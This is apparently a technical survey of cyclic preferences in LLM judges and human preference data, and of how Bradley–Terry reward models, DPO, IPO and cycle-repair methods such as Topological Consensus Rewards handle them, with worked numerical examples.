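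These rates look higher than those in AlpacaEval because they count groups of four answers instead of three. If every pair has a winner, one or two of the four triples in a group with a cycle are cyclic. So a rate of 5.0% means that 1.25% to 2.5% of triples are cyclic, and 8.2% means about 2% to 4%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate of 2.86% for similar chatbots is comparable.

The judge's instructions affect the rate about as much as the choice of judge does. Qwen3-32B's rate ranged from 2.3% to 6.7% across four prompts. Two of these were nearly identical except for their instructions on ties. The rate was 5.7% when the judge was told to declare a tie only in exceptional cases, and 2.3% when it was told to declare one whenever in doubt. Extra ties alone lower the rate, so the second instruction probably didn't make the judge's underlying preferences more consistent.

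Xu and colleagues found the reverse, with more violations when the judge could declare ties. The results are compatible because their measure counts inconsistent ties as violations.

### The case for random error

Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat the cycles as random measurement error. They assume that the answers have a true ranking and that the judge gets each pair right with the same probability, independently of the others. Under this assumption, a wrong comparison is usually in more cycles than a right one. In the earlier example with four outputs, the mistaken win of D over A is in both cyclic triples, and every other comparison is in at most one. A comparison that conflicts with many others is therefore a good candidate for an error.

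Simulations support this reasoning. With 8 to 12 answers and a judge that was right 70% to 90% of the time, 85% of the comparisons dropped by the researchers' repair method were errors, compared with 20% if comparisons were dropped at random. But the researchers gave the simulated judge a true ranking, so these results cannot show whether real judges have one. They acknowledge that an answer can be better in one respect and worse in another, and that their method might then discard real preferences.

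They also cite a training experiment in which a model scored 51.6 on a benchmark when they broke each cycle by dropping a random comparison, and 51.0 when they reversed a random comparison instead. They infer that cycles reflect uncertainty rather than firm but mistaken beliefs. But the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 1 point. Reversing a random comparison would also do harm under almost any theory of what causes cycles, because in a three-way cycle with one error, it reverses a correct comparison two times out of three.

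Judges' accuracy figures suggest that random error accounts for only a small part of their mistakes. With the judging prompt that gave a 6.7% cycle rate, Qwen3-32B chose a rejected answer over the best one in about 14% of the comparisons it didn't call a tie. If it made independent errors at that rate on every pair, about a third of prompts would have a cycle. Ties would lower this figure somewhat, but not to 6.7%. Most of the judge's mistakes are therefore probably of kinds that don't create cycles, such as a steady bias or a swap of two neighbouring answers in its ranking.

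### The case for several rankings

Chawla and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the models' inconsistencies. They tested whether one ranking plus independent noise could explain the choices of seven language models, and rejected that explanation in nearly all cases.

The models were open-weight and had between 7 and 35 billion parameters. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The fourth task came from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. The models judged every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

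Violations remained when the researchers held wording and order fixed, but their excess over the level expected from noise varied widely. The average excess was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Even when the order of the options is held fixed, a constant position bias can produce a cycle from consistent scores. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the model adds 1 to whichever option comes first. If each pair is shown in alphabetical order, A beats B by 1 to 0.6 and B beats C by 1.6 to 1.2, but C beats A by 1.2 to 1. Pooling the choices from both orders cancels this kind of bias, but the pooled choices also failed the test. A bias that changes from pair to pair could still explain some of the violations.

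Chawla and colleagues propose that each model acts as if it had several rankings and drew one at random for each choice. Their mixture model has three steps:

1. Draw ranking k with probability π_k.
2. With probability α_k, ignore the ranking and toss a coin.
3. Otherwise, choose between the two options with the Bradley–Terry model, using the scores that belong to ranking k.

The probability that A beats B is then

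P(A≻B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))],

where r_k(A) is A's score in ranking k. With a single ranking, this is the Bradley–Terry model plus some coin tossing, and it cannot produce a cycle. With three rankings it can, in the same way as the three groups of annotators in the blue sky example. The coin tosses are there because models sometimes refuse to choose in hard moral cases, or state that they are picking at random.

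The fit allows up to five rankings but favours fewer. The researchers calculate an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. They also applied the model to human votes from the Moral Machine and got an effective number of 2.57. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, protects doctors and executives. The votes are pooled from many people, so they show disagreement between people rather than several rankings within one person.

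To check that the extra rankings were not fitting noise, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

### Where the mixture finds only one ranking

In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture model found one ranking or very nearly one. This was true of Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes, and of Gemma 3 12B on every task except moral dilemmas. The other three cases were OLMo 3 7B on half-lives and Qwen 3.6 35B on jokes and city populations.

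If several rankings caused the violations, these cases should have almost none. Some have a lot.

| Model and task | Excess violation, in percentage points | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, half-lives | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, half-lives | 2.1 | 4.1 |
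| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 7.8 | 4.9 |

At least the first three rows must have some cause other than a mixture. One possible cause is noise that depends on the pair, as in the earlier example of two answers that differ by one typo. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish noise that is correlated across items from the presence of several rankings. Four of their fits also did not converge well, and some estimates are close to the maximum of five, where the method was less accurate in their simulations.

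The factual tasks show that inconsistency can be structured without reflecting values. Denver is the 19th largest US city. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking puts it 41st, while two other rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. This is a persistent mistake about one city rather than a plurality of perspectives, and Chawla and colleagues call such cases structured confusion. So even if cycles among answers turn out to be structured, a developer cannot assume they are worth preserving.

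### Choices between gambles, portfolios and prices

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested language models' own choices rather than their judgments of text. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, they had ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles like those Tversky used. Each model chose from five sets of gambles in six formats, which gave 300 sets of choices and 60,000 choices in total. The researchers checked each set of choices against weak stochastic transitivity and against a mixture of transitive rankings.

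Of the 600 tests, 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, meaning that the choices were at least about three times as likely under a model with no transitivity requirement. Ten were evidence against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from versions that Meta fine-tuned for chat or instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Formatting also mattered, since six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave prizes with a dollar sign and chances as percentages.

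Ten of the 300 sets, about 3%, violated the mixture model. Regenwetter and colleagues found two violations in 54 among students, or about 4%, though with a different statistical criterion. The low rate doesn't prove that the models had stable preferences, because they had to answer immediately without reasoning, and near-random choices pass these tests easily.

Larger models seem to have fewer cycles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many different outcomes and found that the probability of a cycle fell sharply with model size, to below 1% for the largest. A single utility function also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Chawla and colleagues' results partly support this. Gemma 4 31B had smaller excess violations than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks, but Qwen 3.6 35B did worse than Qwen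 2.5 14B on the moral dilemmas. A rate below 1% for very different outcomes is also weak evidence about how often cycles occur among similar answers to one prompt, where GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models' choices between investment portfolios were highly transitive, but that the models often treated two identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions changed.

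Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' estimates of amounts of money were consistent, instead of their choices. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of what a user wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel. They asked for the most the user would pay for an item and, in a separate kind of question, how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as attractive as another. If a model's estimates of the most the user would pay are $400 for one flight and $340 for a second, its answer to a direct comparison should be that the first is worth $60 more.

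The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers to separate lasting discrepancies from variation between calls. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that one set of dollar values could explain the averages. They rejected it in all nine combinations of user and product type for five models, and in four for Qwen 3.6 27B. The typical error of the best-fitting values was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

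One of their tests compares the direct difference between two offers with the sum of two smaller steps through a third offer, which checks whether the margins around a loop add up to zero. Depending on the model, between 6% and 69% of these comparisons showed a significant discrepancy, but the direct answer and the sum clearly favoured different offers in at most 4 of 96 cases. GPT-5.5 had 37 discrepancies and no reversals. These results fit Singh and Davidov's distinction between cyclic margins and cyclic preferences well, because the margins often fail to add up but the preferences rarely reverse.

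### Which reading fits better?

The two sides partly measure different things, so both could be right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count cycles, which are rare and mostly seem to involve answers of similar quality. Chawla and colleagues measure departures from a single noisy ranking, which are much more common and usually don't change the order of the options. If a developer finds one cycle in a batch of comparisons that were each judged only once, the most likely explanation is a near-tie or an order effect. But the results from repeated questions are strong evidence against the idea that a judge's answers reflect one score for each option plus independent noise.

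Neither side has shown whether the cycles in training data are stable, and one verdict per pair gives little evidence about this. Suppose one judge has a stable cyclic preference and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. A second judge has the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C and follows it 60% of the time on each pair. With one verdict per pair, the first judge produces a cycle 28% of the time and the second 24%. If the majority of 101 verdicts decides each pair, the first judge produces a cycle about 94% of the time and the second about 2%.

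A decisive experiment would therefore have the same judge compare every pair of answers, about 100 times each, within the groups that developers actually train on. The wording would stay fixed, each pair would be shown in both orders equally often, and every call would be independent. For 100 prompts with four answers each, this takes about 60,000 calls, roughly as many as in the Llama experiment. Most cycles found in the first half of the calls should disappear in the second half if they are random error, but return in the same direction if they are structured.

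When a cycle recurs, the win probabilities would help explain why. If they clearly violate the triangle inequality, the judge probably changes its criterion from pair to pair. If they satisfy it, the judge could be switching between several rankings, but a changing criterion combined with a lot of noise could also produce the cycle. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could put all three pairs into one conversation and repeat it many times, much as Birnbaum did with sessions. If the judge drew one ranking per conversation, its answers would be transitive within each conversation and vary between them. The answers might also be transitive because the judge makes later ones fit earlier ones, so some conversations should present the pairs in a different order.

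The same groups of answers should then go to human annotators. Ford and colleagues recommend this for their own test because people are inconsistent too, and a developer needs to know whether the judge is less consistent than the people it replaces.

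## What does a standard reward model learn from cyclic comparisons?

A standard reward model learns no preference among the options in a perfectly balanced cycle. In the blue sky panel, majorities of 2/3 prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when all three rewards are equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance that either option in a pair is preferred.

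Raising A's reward slightly lowers the loss if A wins more often than the model predicts and raises it if A wins less often. So at the minimum, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, which adds up to 1. Equal rewards predict 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the same holds for B and C. Since the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), only equal rewards minimize it, though their shared value can be any number.

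The average loss is then log 2, or about 0.693 per comparison, the same as predicting 50% every time. A model that predicted the true probabilities would reach 0.637. No reward function can close this gap, because the log odds it implies must add up to zero around the loop. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that the true log odds for the same cycle add up to 3 log 2.

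Three equally good answers would also get equal rewards, so a developer who sees only the rewards cannot tell a cycle from indifference.

### Sampling can decide the order

If annotators compare A with B four times as often as each of the other pairs, the best-fitting rewards become about +0.23 for A, 0 for C and −0.23 for B, even though the preferences are the same.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted, equal sampling | Predicted, A and B compared four times as often |
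|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| B over C | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| C over A | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The model now predicts the winner correctly for A and B but incorrectly for the other two pairs. If annotators compared B with C most often instead, B would get the highest reward, and if they compared C with A most often, C would. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change the rewards.

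*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, apart from constants, the reward model's loss is the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted model can therefore have larger errors on rare pairs.

Unequal sampling can easily happen by accident. If the policy writes A and B four times as often as C, and the developer pairs its outputs at random, A will be paired with B four times as often as either is paired with C.

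*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) connects this to the split between scores and circulation. When all the probabilities are close to 1/2, the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a least-squares fit to the log odds, weighted by sampling frequency. The fit discards the circulating part, and the weights affect what counts as circulating. Xing also found more circulation in human votes from Chatbot Arena than sampling noise could explain. Single scores therefore miss some real structure in those votes, though not necessarily a preference cycle.

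### Rewards follow Borda scores

A general theorem covers both cases. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons between outputs drawn independently from some distribution D, and the reward model can give each output any number. If the loss has a minimum, the reward model that minimizes it ranks outputs by Borda score, which is an output's average win rate against rivals drawn from D.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

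1. At the minimum, a small change in the reward of output y cannot lower the loss. This requires the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z) to be zero when z is drawn from D. A comparison of y with itself counts as a tie.
2. The average of P(y≻z) is y's Borda score. So Borda(y) equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)).
3. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)). Then Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every output y, with the same function f. Since f always increases with t, a higher reward means a higher Borda score, and the reverse.

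In the example with unequal sampling, D gives A and B a probability of 4/9 each and C a probability of 1/9. The Borda scores are 0.56 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.44 for B, and the fitted rewards have the same order.

The equation in step 2 goes back to Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to RLHF, where annotators' choices depend on information missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared, and they add a small penalty on large rewards because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. For example, if one output wins every comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss.

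The theorem describes an idealised case. In practice, annotators typically compare each response with only one other (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*), so the reward model must infer most of the missing probabilities from similar text. Its parameters also link the rewards of different outputs, which can break even basic guarantees. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

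Representing the text in more detail often helps only up to a point. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable loss into two parts, one from treating different responses as identical and one from preferences that no reward can fit. More detail reduces the first part, but it also lets the model distinguish more of the responses that form cycles. In experiments with jokes and types of sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

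Adding detail to a representation cannot raise the best achievable total loss if all the old information is kept, because a reward model can ignore the added distinctions. Any increase in loss presumably comes from limited data or imperfect training. In the balanced cycle, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses equal rewards and has the same total loss whether its representation merges two of them or separates all three.

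### When the majority's favourite loses

Even without a cycle, the output with the highest Borda score can lose to another output by majority vote. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, and the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C agrees with every majority. If each pair is sampled equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit still gives B the highest reward.

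| Answer | Average win rate against the other two | Fitted reward | Rivals beaten by a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.675 | 0.36 | 1 |
| C | 0.275 | −0.80 | 0 |

B's overwhelming win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A, so the fitted model predicts that B beats A 59% of the time, although the true figure is 45%.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the individual rankings that produced the percentages. They could come from a population in which 55% of people rank A ≻ B ≻ C, 35% rank B ≻ C ≻ A, and 10% rank C ≻ B ≻ A. In that case, B is a reasonable compromise, because A is the last choice of 45% of people and B is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours such broadly acceptable answers, and that its critics think it favours bland ones.

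The same percentages could come from annotators who all want the same thing but have little time. For example, C might be a copy of B with an obvious error, while A is much better than both for reasons that take effort to check. Nearly everyone then notices that B is better than C, but judgements about A are close to random. Xing uses a similar example, in which every majority is correct and the fitted reward model still ranks the second-best answer first. Xing also proves that comparisons alone cannot separate how much better an answer is from how easy the difference is to see. The developer would need other evidence, such as the choices of annotators who have more time.

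Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who know how the fit works also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the divided population, A's supporters prefer B to C. If slightly more than 25% of the population (less than half of A's supporters) falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 0.55 and A would get the highest reward.

### One label per pair

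RLHF works well in practice even though it can pass over a Condorcet winner. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, suggest that it works well because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They assume that every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, though different annotators may label different pairs and the labels may contain cycles.

When every win share in the data is 0 or 1, an output's Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beat. Among n outputs, a Condorcet winner beats all n − 1 rivals and every other output beats at most n − 2, so the Condorcet winner gets the highest reward. If the labels form a complete ranking, the rewards reproduce it, and if they form a three-way cycle, all three rewards are equal.

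However, the theorem concerns the winner in the labels, who may not be the winner in the population. Suppose a developer asks a different random person about each pair in the 55%, 55% and 90% example:

- B wins both of its comparisons about 41% of the time.
- A wins both about 30% of the time.
- C wins both about 5% of the time.
- The labels form a cycle about 25% of the time.

B is the most likely winner in the labels, even though the population's favourite is A. A network that learns from many similar prompts, each with a single label, will also average those labels, which brings it back towards the underlying probabilities and their Borda scores. The result is a better explanation of why a reward model can agree with its own data than of why RLHF satisfies the public.

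The assumption that every pair has a label is also hard to meet. Xiao and colleagues cite an OpenAI procedure in which each labeler ranked between four and nine responses. This gives a label for every pair, but a single ranking cannot contain a cycle. With only two responses per prompt, the theorem just means that the preferred response gets the higher reward.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

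When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their labels with a single one for the majority's choice. The developer then minimises

the sum of −log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all pairs in which a majority prefers y to z.

The resulting rewards rank outputs by the number of rivals they beat by majority (the Copeland rule). In the 55%, 55% and 90% example, A beats two rivals, B one and C none, so A ranks first. Extra labels for one pair no longer give it extra weight. In a balanced cycle, each output still beats one rival, so all the rewards are equal.

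The proof is the same as for Borda scores, with each win probability rounded to 0 or 1. It requires every pair to have the same total weight, so every pair must have a majority label. It also assumes that there are no ties and that the majorities are known. Identifying a 55% majority correctly with 95% probability takes about 270 labels for that pair. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more labelers and much more data.

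According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already reduce disagreements to majority labels because they regard the minority labels as noise. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. Discarding minority labels is usually an improvement when they are careless errors, but it substantially reduces the influence of a minority with different values.

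### How policy training enlarges small gaps

In the cycle with unequal sampling, the rewards differ by less than half a point, but policy training magnifies these differences. If the three answers start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, the ideal trained policy produces A about 90% of the time, C 9% and B 1%. The population is evenly divided among the three, and A dominates only because annotators compared it with B more often.

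Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. This is enough for a system that writes several answers and returns the one with the highest reward. But when training includes a KL penalty, the size of the differences between rewards matters too.

Those sizes can depend on tiny errors in one-sided comparisons. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that when a Bradley–Terry model predicts some probabilities close to 0 or 1, small changes in them can greatly change its other predictions. Suppose A beats a terrible answer 99% of the time and B beats it 98% of the time. The model then predicts that A beats B 67% of the time. With 98% for A instead of 99%, it would predict 50%, and with 99.9%, it would predict 95%. The policy's choice between two good answers would then depend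 on how each compared with a terrible one.

### Near-duplicate outputs

Because a Borda score is an average over rivals, it also depends on which rivals are in the dataset. Suppose the balanced cycle also includes an exact copy of B, and annotators choose between the two copies at random. A then has two rivals that it beats 2/3 of the time and only one that it loses to. With equal sampling, the fitted rewards are about +0.17 for A, 0 for both copies of B, and −0.17 for C. Duplicating B has helped A, although nobody's opinion of any answer has changed. Majority labels have the same problem, since A beats two rivals by majority and C beats only one.

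Chatbots often write the same answer in slightly different words. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding such a near-duplicate can substantially change the rewards in standard RLHF. In the paper's small experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who placed different importance on food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates to the dataset changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art.

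Their remedy gives less weight to crowded outputs. They represent each output as a point in space and weight it by the size of the region closer to it than to any other output. Near-duplicates then share roughly the weight a single output would have. In the cycle with two copies of B, giving each copy half the weight makes all the rewards equal again. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave almost the same average rewards with and without near-duplicates.

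The remedy depends on a good measure of similarity. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close together as points but mean opposite things, so their weights would be too small. The proof avoids this by assuming that nearby points have similar value to every annotator. Procaccia and colleagues designed the Paris case to show the problem, and they don't claim that the problem is common.

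### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. It treats

τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

as the reward of output y and puts this into the usual loss. Here π(y) is the new probability of y and π_ref(y) is the old one. If the policy can take any form, the minimum is the same as before. A balanced cycle with equal sampling leaves the policy unchanged, and comparing A with B four times as often again leads to a policy that writes A 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues extend their result about unfittable preferences to DPO as well.

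DPO can also produce an extreme policy when the data contain no disagreement. If A wins every comparison with B, the training loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely relative to B, whatever the value of τ. With a separate reward model, the developer can restrain this by limiting the rewards. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) cites the lack of this safeguard as one reason DPO policies may come to always give the same answer.

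Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object to replacing pairwise preferences with a reward for each output. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises

the policy's win rate against a fixed policy μ − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The fixed policy μ is usually the one that generated the training outputs. This objective makes sense for any set of win probabilities, including cyclic ones. Win rates also lie between 0 and 1, whereas DPO's implicit rewards are unbounded. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) therefore credits IPO with both allowing non-transitive preferences and reducing over-optimisation.

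Even so, IPO's solution gives each output a single score. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO as ordinary RLHF in which the reward is the output's win rate against μ. This win rate is a Borda score with rivals drawn from μ. If μ produces all three answers equally often, IPO does not shift the policy towards any answer in a balanced cycle, and in the 55%, 55% and 90% example it favours B over the Condorcet winner, as Bradley–Terry does.

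The loss that developers use for IPO makes the same point. For each comparison, it penalises the squared difference between 1/(2τ) and

log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser. If A beats B 2/3 of the time, the labels pull this gap towards +1/(2τ) in two cases out of three and towards −1/(2τ) in the third. On average, they pull A ahead of B by 1/(6τ). A balanced cycle pulls B ahead of C and C ahead of A by the same amount, but the three gaps must add up to zero. With equal sampling, the least-squares solution is to make all of them zero.

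When μ is not balanced, the result of IPO depends on how often μ produces each output. Suppose the reference policy, which also serves as μ, produces B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each. A has the highest win rate because it usually beats B. With τ = 0.1, ideal training raises A from 10% to 28% and lowers C from 10% to 3%. If a developer repeats this, using each new policy as the next reference, the policy will eventually produce mostly A. C then has the highest win rate, so training starts to favour C, and later B. Each round improves on the previous policy, but the favoured answer keeps cycling.

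## Can cycles be removed before training?

A developer can always remove cycles by dropping some comparisons before training, but choosing which ones to drop is hard. If there is a true ranking behind the comparisons, the cycles help locate the errors. If there isn't, dropping a comparison may discard a real preference.

### How cycles point to errors

Suppose five answers have the true ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E, and an LLM judge gets each pair right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If it wrongly picks E over B, this will probably create a cycle. C lies between B and E in the true ranking, so the judge picks B over C and C over E with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which completes the cycle B ≻ C ≻ E ≻ B. D completes a cycle with the same probability. A completes one only if the judge wrongly picks B over A and correctly picks A over E, which has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.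 The wrong pick is therefore in 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 1.44 three-way cycles on average.

If the judge correctly picks B over E, every cycle through that comparison requires at least one mistake elsewhere, and the average falls to 0.24. Liu, Zhang and colleagues generalize this result. When a judge is right with probability p, a wrong comparison between answers far apart in the ranking is in at least about p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as a correct one. This ratio is 4 when p is 0.8 and 9 when p is 0.9.

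Checking for cycles does not catch mistakes that swap two adjacent items in the ranking, but these mistakes usually matter less because adjacent items are often close in quality.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

Liu, Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a method called Topological Consensus Rewards, which has four steps.

1. Build the graph of arrows from the judge's comparisons of every pair of answers to a prompt.
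2. Order the answers with the shortcut of Eades, Lin and Smyth, which puts unbeaten answers first and winless ones last, and otherwise goes by wins minus losses.
3. Drop every arrow that points backwards, from a lower answer to a higher one.
4. Score each answer by its wins minus its losses among the remaining comparisons.

In one example, a judge's comparisons among five answers follow the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E, except that E beats B.

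| Answer | Wins minus losses before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | −2 |
| E | −2 | −3 |

The method ranks A first because nothing beats it. Among the other four, B and C each have two wins and one loss. If the method ranks B next, only E's win over B contradicts the ranking, so it keeps nine of the ten comparisons. The repaired scores then no longer tie B with C or D with E. If the method ranks C next, it has to drop two comparisons, so the result depends on how it breaks the tie between B and C.

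The scores then go to an algorithm such as GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the policy more likely to write those that score above the group's average. Some other training methods need a graph without cycles from the start. One is the method in *Beyond Pairs* (2026), which extends direct preference optimization from separate pairs to a whole graph of preferences.

### Does repair improve training?

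Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts. They compared their method with two other rewards based on the same kind of judgements. These were each answer's win rate and an Elo rating, which rises or falls after each comparison. They trained each model five times with each reward and tested the results on three chatbot benchmarks. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

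| Benchmark | Model | Win rate | Elo | Repaired comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 14B | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 8B | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 14B | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 7.87 ± 0.06 | 8.06 ± 0.10 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 8B | 6.89 ± 0.16 | 7.31 ± 0.10 | 7.46 ± 0.08 |
| WritingBench | 14B | 8.44 ± 0.04 | 8.32 ± 0.04 | 8.56 ± 0.05 |
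| WritingBench | 8B | 8.39 ± 0.04 | 8.19 ± 0.07 | 8.37 ± 0.04 |

The improvement from repair looks real but small. Repair came first in five of the six rows. With only five runs per method, none of its leads on Arena-Hard is statistically significant at the 5% level, but its leads with the 14B model on the other two benchmarks are clearer. Repair also came first on Arena-Hard with each of four judging prompts, by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

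It is less clear that removing cycles caused the improvement. The researchers also tried HodgeRank, which uses the score part of a Hodge decomposition as the reward and drops no comparisons. When the judge has compared every pair, these scores are wins minus losses, divided by the number of answers. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so HodgeRank and the win rate should have the same effect, except perhaps in how they count ties. Yet the 14B model scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard with HodgeRank and 51.6 with the win rate. Chance or the treatment of ties must explain that gap, which is more than half of repair's lead over the win rate.

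If a group has no cycle, repair drops nothing, and the reward is again wins minus losses. HodgeRank is therefore the fairest comparison for the effect of removing cycles. Repair scored 0.4 points higher than HodgeRank, well within the variation between runs.

### Filtering a judge's training data

A developer can also use cycles to clean the judge's training data. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for groups of answers in which a chain of wins leads from any answer to any other. In the five-answer example, B, C, D and E form such a group, and A is outside it. They remove the comparisons that cause cycles and fine-tune a judge on the rest. This reduced the judge's non-transitivity by 13.8%.

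They also asked people to judge some of the comparisons.

| | Discarded comparisons | Kept comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | 34.4% | 52.6% |
| Agreement between model and people | 51.2% | 80.6% |

The filter clearly finds comparisons that are hard or controversial, but low agreement doesn't show that they are errors. In the blue sky panel, where every majority is 2/3, two annotators drawn at random agree on a pair only 5/9 of the time (about 56%), whereas they would always agree on an answer that everyone prefers. A filter that removes cycles would remove some of the panel's comparisons, and their low human agreement would make them look like bad data.

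Removing too much data can also do harm. *SAFER* (2025) describes a filter that uses a reward model's internal activity, rather than cycles, to find bad safety comparisons. When the researchers removed between 2% and 10% of the data, a small reward model performed best with 4% removed. They suggest that heavier filtering discards rare but informative cases.

### The nearest ranking may not be unique

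*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* treats repair as a general problem for any agent with inconsistent preferences. One of its methods tries every ranking and counts the arrows it would have to add or remove to turn the actual preferences into that ranking. Reversing an arrow takes two edits, and filling in a missing comparison takes one. The method returns the ranking that needs the fewest edits, or all of them if several tie.

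Another method removes the smallest set of arrows needed to break every cycle, then lists every ranking that agrees with the remaining arrows. If several sets tie for smallest, it does this for each of them. The essay proves that the two methods always return the same rankings.

For a balanced cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, they return three.

| Ranking | Comparisons it contradicts | Edits |
|---|---|---|
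| A ≻ B ≻ C | C over A | 2 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | A over B | 2 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | B over C | 2 |
| A ≻ C ≻ B | B over C, C over A | 4 |
| B ≻ A ≻ C | A over B, C over A | 4 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | A over B, B over C | 4 |

Each of the three nearest rankings puts a different answer first, and the comparisons don't favour any of them. The number of tied rankings grows quickly with the number of cycles. If nine answers form three such cycles, one above another, then 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rankings are equally near.

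Training requires one set of rewards, so the program has to choose one arbitrarily. If Topological Consensus Rewards happens to place A first, it drops C's win over A, and the scores of A, B and C change from 0 each to 1, 0 and −1.

Dropping a comparison to break the cycle is a bad choice even if a true ranking exists and the cycle comes from random error. Suppose the judge gets each pair right 90% of the time. All three comparisons in the cycle are equally likely to be wrong, and the one the method drops is correct about 63% of the time. So A, which now has the highest reward, is probably worse than C, which has the lowest. Leaving the three answers tied would be better.

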